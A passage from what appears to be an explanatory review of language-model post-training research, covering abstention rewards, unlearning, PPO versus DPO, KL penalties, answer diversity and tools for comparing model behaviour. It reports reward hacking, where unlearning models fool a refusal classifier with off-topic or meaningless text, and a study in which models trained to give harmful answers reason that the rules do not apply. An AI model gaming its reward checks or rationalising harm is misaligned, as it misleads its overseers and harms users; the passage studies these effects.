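Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to find this balance. Most attempts fail early in training, so the fallback receives more reward and becomes more common. Once the policy rarely samples an attempt, the update that could restore attempts shrinks towards zero. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, GRPO with b = 0.4 soon produced a policy that always went to the safe square. With a similar method, b = 0.1 almost eliminated the fallback, while every tested value of 0.3 or higher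 left only the fallback.

The team's method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − b) · log P(success) + b · log(1 − P(error))

The slope of log P is 1/P, so successes count for more when they are rare, which keeps the policy from getting stuck. This objective also changes the optimal policy. Suppose a model has a fixed 10 per cent chance of solving a problem whenever it tries, and b = 0.8. Under the plain reward it should never try, but under this objective it should try about 22 per cent of the time.

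Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B base models on maths problems, using five values of b. Each prompt ended with an instruction matched to the value of b, ranging from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, the 4B model's error rate was 79.1 per cent with the boldest instruction and 8.9 per cent with the most cautious one. Its success rate differed by only 3.1 points, so an accuracy score would barely show the change. However, both results come from the same model given different instructions, so they don't compare two training choices.

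The researchers also made RLCR models abstain whenever their stated confidence fell below a threshold. GracefulRL solved more problems than RLCR at a given error rate, but the two methods differ in both objective and prompts. GracefulRL's caution carried over to unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other subjects. On these questions, the GracefulRL model given the most cautious instruction made better-judged abstentions than the standard instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B.

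More cautious models sometimes succeeded more often. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a language model trained with a fallback reward of b = 0.5 won 77.4 per cent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 per cent. A model trained without a fallback reward won 67.4 per cent and hit a mine in 17.0 per cent. Its errors clustered late in the game, when a risky move was often the only way left to earn any reward. The researchers suggest that learning to play safe led the first model to board positions that were easier to win from.

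### Training a model to avoid a topic

Developers sometimes want a model to avoid a topic even when it knows the answer. Unlearning is training that aims to stop a model from revealing particular knowledge. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tried to make Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, "forget" ten famous people, including Karl Marx and Bruce Lee. A model asked about Lee's fighting style should ideally say something useful about martial arts without revealing anything specific to him.

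The researchers compared four rewards for GRPO:

- The word-list reward pays 1 if the answer contains no forbidden term and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward also pays 0 for a forbidden term. Otherwise it pays 0.4, plus up to 0.6 if a classifier judges that the answer isn't a refusal.
- The rubric reward pays 0 for a refusal. An AI judge scores other answers, with full marks for useful general information that doesn't leak.
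- The refusal reward pays the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is a refusal.

In the main comparison, each model was first fine-tuned briefly on general answers. Every reward used the same starting model, prompts and training settings. A different AI judge then labelled answers to 60 new questions per person. The table gives the median across the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model. An answer can have more than one label. The rubric reward's figure for "refuses or avoids" is high because that label includes changing the subject.

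| Reward | Useful general answer | Leaks specific facts | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-refusal | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The same wording could also have opposite effects on models of different sizes. With the word-list reward, the smallest model refused or avoided 98 per cent of questions and leaked on 2.5 per cent. The largest refused or avoided 18 per cent but leaked on half, since a model can reveal a fact without using any listed word.

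Some models learned to get the classification that earned a reward without doing what the researchers wanted. In a run without the initial fine-tuning, a model trained with the anti-refusal reward learned to respond to a question about Marx with paragraphs about its programming and the law, which the classifier did not count as a refusal. Under the refusal reward, a 7-billion-parameter model responded to a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative," which the classifier counted as a refusal.

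The initial fine-tuning mattered because GRPO can only reinforce answers that a model already gives occasionally. Without that fine-tuning, the rubric reward produced a usable training signal for five of the ten people at the smallest size and for none at the largest.

RWKU, an established unlearning benchmark, did not detect most of these differences. Its forget score, which measures how much target-specific knowledge a model still reveals, fell under all four rewards. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the median drop was 0.32 with the word-list reward, 0.26 with the refusal reward and 0.22 with the anti-refusal reward. These drops are similar but not equal, and each combination of person, model size and reward had only one training run. A developer who looked only at the forget score could not tell that one of these models refused or avoided every question while another gave useful general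 answers to 95 per cent of them.

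## What the training method changes when the goal is the same

Two developers can start from the same model and aim at the same objective but end up with different policies because they used different training methods. PPO and DPO both seek the best policy under a KL penalty, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both find it under ideal conditions: unlimited preference data, exact optimisation, and networks that can represent the true reward and the best policy.

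Real training doesn't meet these conditions. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and different methods take different paths towards the optimum. PPO learns from answers generated by the current policy, whereas basic DPO learns from stored answers. If the network can't represent the best policy, its approximation depends on how the method measures the difference from that policy. The starting model also matters, because a method can only strengthen answers that appear during training.

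### PPO and DPO on identical data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets. Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Meta's Llama 2. DPO trained the model directly on each dataset, while PPO used prompts from the dataset and a reward model trained on it.

Averaged over the five datasets, PPO scored only 0.7 points higher than DPO overall and 0.1 points higher for following instructions. But it scored 2.9 points higher for coding and 2.5 points lower for truthfulness. The PPO models were also "far more likely" to reason step by step on maths and reasoning problems, even without worked examples to copy. Ivison and colleagues suggest this may explain PPO's 1.3-point advantage in reasoning.

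The pair trained on Nectar, a dataset of AI-generated answers and preferences, is close to a matched comparison. The two models' overall scores differ by 0.3 points, but some category scores differ by far more.

| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| Reasoning | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Coding | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| Truthfulness | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| Instruction following | 48.4 | 47.4 |

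Switching from DPO to PPO adds a reward model, a value model and fresh answers from the policy all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which matters most. The fresh answers could plausibly explain the step-by-step reasoning. If the policy occasionally works through a problem and gets a higher reward, PPO can reinforce this behavior even when the stored answers contain few examples of it.

### Which policies each method can reach

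Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO finds by exactly optimising a well-fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that minimising the DPO loss can also produce policies that PPO cannot reach.

Their example has three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the rater preferred the first answer to the second. If a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for those two answers, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, regardless of the third answer's probability. A policy that gives the first answer 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't produce the policy that favours the third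 answer, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer whose starting probability is zero.

The example works only if that probability is exactly zero. Language models give almost any text a tiny positive probability, and the single comparison doesn't constrain the reward model's score for the third answer either. If that score were high enough, the 90 per cent policy would be optimal for PPO too. The more important difference in practice is that PPO generates answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them, while basic DPO trains only on answers in its dataset. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO gave such answers low probabilities and reached the best policy.

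PPO also beat DPO in all of Xu and colleagues' tests on language models, from dialogue to programming contests. Later theory is less one-sided. Shi and colleagues show that the better method depends on which network is the weaker one:

- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, PPO-style training does at least as well as DPO. It learns the reward first and then finds the best policy the network can manage.
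- If the policy network is good enough but the reward model isn't, DPO does at least as well, since it avoids the reward model's errors.
- If both fall short, either method can win. Online DPO, which collects preferences on fresh answers, can sometimes beat both.

A separate reward model can also do better than DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n, while the error of a reward model that uses this sparsity can be roughly k · log(d)/n. With 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, these expressions equal 0.1 and about 0.0035, ignoring constants.

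### Later comparisons of methods

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with eight methods at up to four sizes and found that the ranking of the methods depended on model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO did best on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with 58.0 per cent accuracy. SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length and has no reference model, scored 38.7 per cent, the lowest of the five methods that learn from stored answers. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored the highest of those five, with 85.8 per cent, but Li did not run GRPO at that size.

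Much of the difference came from formatting. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's answers were unusually well formatted, while supervised fine-tuning lost 3.9 points because the marking program didn't recognise correct answers in the wrong format. On MATH, a set of competition problems harder than GSM8K, the five 1.5-billion-parameter models that Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other. SimPO and KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs, scored 26.7 and 26.6 per cent on MATH but were 12.5 points apart on GSM8K.

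GRPO and DPO also treat the same pair of answers differently. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example in which answers a and b have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If GRPO samples only these two, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training discourages b. If the group also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, b is above average, so training encourages it, and the gap between the advantages of a and b shrinks from 2 to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between a and b doesn't depend on other answers. Experiments with feedback from different demographic groups have also found a difference between the two methods.

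*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful answers. Both methods used the same prompts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5 per cent to between 51 and 54 per cent, but left greedy accuracy, measured with the model always picking the most probable next token, essentially unchanged. Comparing greedy accuracy alone would therefore miss that the fine-tuned model gives right answers more consistently when sampled. GRPO raised both measures, with sampled accuracy reaching 70 to 77 per cent.

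The training method can also affect how much a model relies on the text it is given. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), gains in following the supplied context were small with GRPO, moderate with supervised fine-tuning and largest with DPO. The training data and rewards also differed between methods, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of the method.

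### The direction of the KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one it averages over. The standard penalty, called the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers, while the forward KL averages over the answers of the distribution the policy is compared with. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that the two can favour different solutions when a model can't match its target exactly. Minimising the forward KL typically spreads the model's probability over all the target's likely answers, while minimising the reverse KL often concentrates it on a few.

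As an illustration, suppose the ideal policy gives each of two good answers 49.5 per cent of the time and a bad answer 1 per cent, but the network can produce only one of two approximations to it.

| Approximation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98% on one good answer, 1% on each of the others | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| One-third on each answer | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated policy because the even policy gives the bad answer far too often, while forward KL is lower for the even policy because the concentrated policy almost never gives the second good answer.

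Maximising the usual training objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the policy and the ideal policy π′. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this makes current methods for training reasoning prone to settling on a single solution. Minimising the forward KL would help, but it requires samples from π′, which are impractical to obtain. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small β makes the problem worse. As β shrinks, any advantage in the share of correct answers eventually matters more than how far a policy is from the starting model. A network that can't represent the full range of correct answers may then do best by repeating a few reliable ones.

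Developers can also switch the direction of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting model, between forward and reverse. This changes which policy is best, as in the earlier two-answer example based on *EMA Policy Gradient*, so the goal is no longer quite the same. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse penalty worked better for maths on a small Qwen3 model, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers too random. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier DPO experiments in which reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least diversity, while forward KL gave the most diversity but somewhat lower accuracy.

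### When several solutions are correct

A correctness reward gives every correct solution the same score, so it doesn't determine how often the model should use each one. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses how GRPO, DPO and STaR affect these frequencies. STaR repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them.

Let pₐ and p_b be the probabilities of two correct solutions, and ρ the total probability of all correct solutions. The analysis tracks log(pₐ/p_b), which is zero when the two solutions are equally likely.

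- Under STaR, it changes at the rate (pₐ − p_b)/ρ. The more common solution pulls ahead, and the larger its lead, the faster it does so.
- Under GRPO, the rate is zero because both solutions earn the same advantage. Their ratio stays the same on average, but nothing corrects random changes caused by sampling a limited number of answers.
- Under DPO, the rate has the opposite sign to log(pₐ/p_b), which pushes the two towards equal probability.

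For example, suppose a model has almost stopped making mistakes and uses solution a 60 per cent of the time and solution b 40 per cent. In the STaR equation, a's share rises to 92 per cent after 4 units of training time and 99.8 per cent after 8. DPO moves the shares towards 50 per cent each. GRPO doesn't push the shares either way, so they drift at random. If the drift continues until one solution takes over, the winner will be a in 60 per cent of runs and b in 40 per cent. Accuracy is nearly perfect in every case, so it can't be used to tell these outcomes apart.

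These patterns depend on how the analysis models learning. Its equations assume that equal advantages change two probabilities by the same proportion. In the simpler setting that Shang and colleagues studied, the more common of two equally rewarded solutions gains faster, so it would pull ahead under GRPO too. If STaR exactly fitted the solutions it kept, it would reproduce their 60:40 ratio. The methods could therefore differ less in real training than in the analysis. Equal probabilities also don't guarantee much variety, because two solutions may differ only in wording.

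PPO and GRPO can also differ in how varied they leave a model's answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compares the two on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The PPO models' answers lost randomness faster. These models were less likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but more likely to get all 32 right. With PPO, a model tended either to master a type of solution or to stop using it. The experiment used only one seed for PPO, so some of the difference could be chance.

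### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin and colleagues tried to preserve variety by changing which answers the model learns from. In standard preference training, developers often generate a pool of answers, score them and pair the best with the worst. Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, instead uses the most unusual answer near the top score as the preferred answer and the most typical answer near the bottom score as the rejected one. It then applies the ordinary DPO loss. A setting called ρ (unrelated to the ρ above) determines how near the top or bottom an answer must score, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

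In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The original model used the name Astrid in more than 10 per cent of its answers. The reward was 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, so the choice of name didn't affect it. The researchers generated 10,000 answers from each trained model. To measure diversity, they divided the number of different names by the number of valid answers, did the same for cities and occupations, and averaged the three results. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored quality.

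| Training | Diversity | Quality score | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| DPO, stored answers | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DPO, fresh answers | 8.5% | 0.139 | 100.0% |
| DivPO, stored answers | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| DivPO, fresh answers | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

The DivPO rows use the version that favours rare words. With fresh answers, DPO and DivPO produced almost the same quality and validity, but DivPO's answers were more than six times as diverse. This is close to a matched comparison because the methods differed mainly in how preference pairs were chosen. The two DPO rows also isolate the effect of fresh answers fairly well. Fresh answers can compound a loss of variety, because a model that produces less varied answers then trains on them. With DivPO, fresh answers increased diversity instead. However, the task used only one prompt,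 and ArmoRM gave all the models similar scores, so equal quality scores are weak evidence that the answers were equally good.

In the second experiment, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times and "global" 10 times. The DivPO model used 58 different words, and none appeared more than five times. Both sets had an average quality score of 0.1512. But this is one title chosen as an illustration. Over all the test titles, the same DivPO setting (ρ = 30 per cent) gave 74.6 per cent more diversity and 6.4 per cent lower quality than DPO.

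DivPO's advantage over DPO was smaller when the researchers used the words as prompts for full stories. At the same quality score, 0.1638, stories based on DPO's words contained 708 different words per title and those based on DivPO's contained 709. Larger values of ρ produced more varied stories, but with slightly lower scores.

### What the starting model makes possible

Reinforcement learning struggles to teach a behaviour that the starting model never shows, as the unlearning experiments illustrated. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using an exact line about life being like a box of chocolates as the target behaviour. Before reinforcement learning began, they made one version of each of four Qwen models more likely to produce the line and another almost unable to produce it. They then rewarded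 the models only for including the complete line.

| Model | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Made more likely | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Made more likely | 42.8% | 100.0% |

None of the versions that were made almost unable to produce the line learned to produce it. Small differences in the initial chance of producing the line matter so much because a model cannot learn how to succeed from a group with no successful answers. If training samples eight answers at a time, a model with a 3.5 per cent chance of producing the line in each answer does so at least once in about 25 per cent of groups. With a 0.5 per cent chance, the figure is about 4 per cent.

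Partial credit can lead a model to an answer it rarely gives. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the line, its success rate rose from 0.5 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition maths problem, which it solved 4 per cent of the time at first. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10 per cent, whereas an AI judge that gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92 per cent. A version of the model that had been trained to avoid the right answer never solved the problem with either reward, though it learned to earn some of the partial credit. The judge's steps came from the solution to this problem, so the results don't show that the model would then solve others.

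Even a random reward can have opposite effects on different models. Clay and colleagues trained models on a small set of maths problems and scored their answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate, probably because the training reinforced good solutions it already tended to give. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, but its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points.

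### Traces of earlier character training

The starting model can also affect behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers gave some copies character training, which used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach a short written constitution with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. They then trained these copies and the original model with a reward for breaking the rule against harm in certain situations.

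Character training slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't prevent it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the test requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model. After 120 steps, the rates were 85 to 91 per cent for the character-trained models and 92 per cent for the original. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was also slower to change, at 59 per cent after 60 steps, so that rule wasn't the specific cause of the delay.

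By the end of training, the models' reasoning differed much more than their rates of harmful answers. Among the character-trained models' harmful answers, 92 per cent followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model, whose reasoning often included no justification. The character-trained models' reasoning was also more likely to include a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it. Yet even when harmful answers followed such a statement or question, 72 per cent of them relied on a reading of the rule that was too narrow to cover the request, compared with 25 per cent for the original model.

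The reward depended only on the final answer, so training put no direct pressure on the reasoning. Some other effects of character training survived, including most of the preference for the chosen cheeses. If the harmful-answer rate counts as the overall score, this is close to a matched comparison, although character training combined three stages. Another AI model classified the reasoning. The evidence comes from one model and a deliberately artificial reward, so the size of the difference could change with other models or more realistic training.

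## Measuring how two models differ in behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, researchers measured traits they had chosen in advance, such as length or confidence. Comparing whole behavioural profiles requires measuring many traits at once and, ideally, finding differences nobody expected. Researchers have tried scoring models on a list of traits, having a language model search for differences, and writing prompts that force models to choose between two values.

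### Scoring traits from a list

Feedback Forensics, the toolkit that Findeis and colleagues built, has a standard list of 40 traits. They include using bold text, being polite, complimenting the user's question, refusing to answer and making confident statements. To profile a model, a researcher collects its answers to a set of prompts and pairs each one with another model's answer to the same prompt. The procedure then has three steps:

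1. A simple program marks which answer in each pair came from the model under study.
2. An AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments) reads each pair in random order. For every trait, it picks the answer that shows more of the trait, or says that both or neither do.
3. The toolkit calculates how well the judge's picks match the program's marks.

Findeis and colleagues call the result the trait's strength:

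strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs on which the judge picked one answer over the other. κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of relevant pairs on which the judge picked the studied model's answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 because the order is random.

Suppose the judge picks an answer on 80 of 100 pairs, and picks the studied model's answer on 60 of those 80. Relevance is 0.8 and pₒ is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5 and strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because chance is fixed at 0.5, strength also equals the number of pairs the studied model wins on the trait minus the number it loses, divided by the total number of pairs: (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

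The usual version of kappa would fail here because it estimates chance agreement from how often each labeller picks the answer stored first, and the studied model's answer is always stored in the same place. In the example, chance agreement would be 0.75, the same as the actual agreement, so kappa would be zero. When Findeis and colleagues tried the usual version on ten models and 40 traits, all 400 results were zero or undefined.

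A model could also get a strength of 0.4 if only 40 pairs were relevant and it won all of them. Strength measures how often one answer shows more of a trait, but not how much more. A model that always wrote one extra sentence could score as high on verbosity as a model that always wrote twice as much.

### Model families over time

Findeis and colleagues used 500 English prompts from Arena to compare ten models, released over about a year, with GPT-4o. The table shows the strength of four traits. A positive number means the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did.

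| Model | Verbose | Bold and italics | Compliments the question | Ethical considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
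| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

All ten models mentioned ethical considerations about as often as GPT-4o. The rate of compliments varied at first but is close to zero in the latest model of each family, while formatting still differs widely.

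The ChatGPT models changed the most. For each family and trait, the researchers took the gap between the highest and lowest strength, then averaged the gaps over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT models were also released closer together than the Claude or Gemini models, which makes the larger gap more striking. The models are finished products that differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't show which training choices caused the changes.

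### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Simon Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025), which was different from the released model. Arena then said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and tightened its policies.

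Findeis and colleagues took the experimental version's answers from the published data and had the released version answer the same prompts. The experimental version was more verbose in at least 97 per cent of pairs (strength 0.97). It also used more bold and italics (0.96), was more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more with the user (0.95). It used less formal language (−0.37) and was slightly worse at following a requested output format (−0.14).

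The two versions did not have equal leaderboard scores. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version ranked second on Arena, while the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. When Arena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to fifth. Length and formatting seem to explain a small part of its high rank, although the adjustment may have missed other traits that raters like, such as enthusiasm. "Customized" could also refer to several changes in training, so this pair fails both conditions for a matched comparison.

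### How much depends on the judge

To test the AI judge, Findeis and colleagues repeated the comparison of model families with Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some results changed substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more polite than GPT-4o according to the Gemini judge (0.47) but less polite according to the Claude judge (−0.22). GPT-5.1-Chat's strength for casual language was 0.03 with one judge and 0.63 with the other.

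The researchers also looked for bias towards models from a judge's own family, using the GPT models as a baseline because neither judge belongs to that family. Suppose that switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge lowers the politeness score by 0.2 for GPT models and by 0.3 for Gemini models. The shared drop of 0.2 suggests that the judges have different standards of politeness, and the remaining 0.1 is specific to Gemini models.

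Averaged over all traits, these family-specific shifts favoured the judge's own family by only 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude. On a single trait, however, they were typically around 0.1 and reached 0.54. The researchers couldn't tell whether a judge prefers its own family or just interprets a trait in a way that suits that family's style. Either way, one judge isn't enough to establish a gap of 0.1 between two families on one trait. The large formatting differences are better supported, because both judges gave all three Gemini models at least 0.65 for bold and italics and gave the two later ChatGPT models −0.43 or lower.

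Some traits are also harder to judge than others. On ten traits that two of the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the same answer as they did 88 per cent of the time on average, but only 64 per cent for factual correctness. It tended to rate longer, better formatted and more confident answers as more correct, which may be partly accurate and partly bias.

A fixed list also misses traits that aren't on it. None of the 40 traits concerns fantasy creatures, so the standard list would not have revealed OpenAI's goblins.

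### Searching for differences nobody listed

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for the differences. GPT-4o reads small batches of answer pairs and proposes axes, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models then compare each pair on each axis. They read the pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops an axis if the judges barely agree (kappa below 0.2) or if it hardly separates the models (an average score below 0.05, calculated the same way as strength). It then looks for new axes in the pairs that the remaining axes misclassify.

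In real conversations where users compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the ten best axes identified which model wrote an answer 80 per cent of the time. They predicted which answer the user preferred only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the differences may not have mattered to users, and individual votes are noisy.

Dunlap and colleagues also used VibeCheck on models they describe as similar in accuracy but different in appeal to users. On competition maths, for example, Llama 405B often overexplained its reasoning compared with GPT-4o. Since these models come from different companies, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one training choice.

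The search can miss important differences. In a test comparing answers by people with answers by GPT-3.5, VibeCheck found most of the ten differences that human annotators had listed, but missed GPT-3.5's tendency to make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which proposed the axes, tends to overlook this difference. The measurements can also depend on the toolkit. Findeis and colleagues used both toolkits with the same judge model to measure how strongly expert raters favoured verbose answers. Feedback Forensics gave 0.23 and VibeCheck gave about zero.

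### Testing a proposed difference on new prompts

A language model that reads 20 pairs of answers will nearly always find something to say about them, even if the difference is a coincidence. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore propose differences on one set of prompts and test them on another:

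1. They group prompts with similar meanings into contexts. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
2. In each context, they set some prompts aside, keeping all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split.
3. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to the other prompts and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.
4. A second language model receives the hypothesis and a single answer to one of the set-aside prompts, with the author's identity hidden. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
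5. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the two models better than chance.

The researchers use AUC to measure how well each hypothesis separates the models. This is the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for confidence. Here, AUC is the chance that a random answer from one model gets a higher score than a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Even if two models were identical, 135 tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about seven false findings. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses to 5 per cent. The procedure ranks the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this strong if there were no difference) from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number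 of tests. It accepts the hypothesis with the last p-value at or below its limit, along with all those ranked before it.

Suppose five hypotheses have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. Without the correction, the fourth would also have passed.

The researchers tested whether the method finds real differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to adopt a particular persona. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and looked for each persona using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona. On average, 65 per cent of the contexts produced such a hypothesis.

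But almost all the hypotheses passed the statistical test, including those that didn't describe the persona. These usually described a related but vaguer trait, and their average AUC was still 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the hypotheses that described the persona correctly. A hypothesis can therefore distinguish two models well without being the best description of what changed. An instruction to adopt a persona is also likely to be easier to detect than many effects of training.

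### What the tests found in modified models

Pope and colleagues then compared three models with modified versions:

- Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.
- Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly.
- Unlearning trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three sets. Persona covers personality and opinions, BOLD tests for stereotypes in open-ended text, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

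| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

Distillation made the model reason step by step, as expected, but it also made the model reject harmful requests more consistently and describe itself more often as an AI without personal goals. The original model sometimes wandered off the subject or took on a power-seeking persona.

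Knowledge editing had stranger side effects. The edited model often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so that edit probably affected more than its target. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change.

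The unlearned model seemed unaffected on the Persona prompts, but on BOLD it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The effect was mild, since the best hypothesis had an AUC of only 0.644.

Each comparison involves one kind of change to a model, but none of the changes was reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not match the models on an overall score. The accepted hypotheses tend to combine several claims, which the test can't confirm separately. A language model summarised the recurring themes, and the researchers did not test those summaries statistically.

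### Simple and complex search methods

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of searching for differences. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences in each pair of answers, a program groups similar items, and a language model summarises each group.

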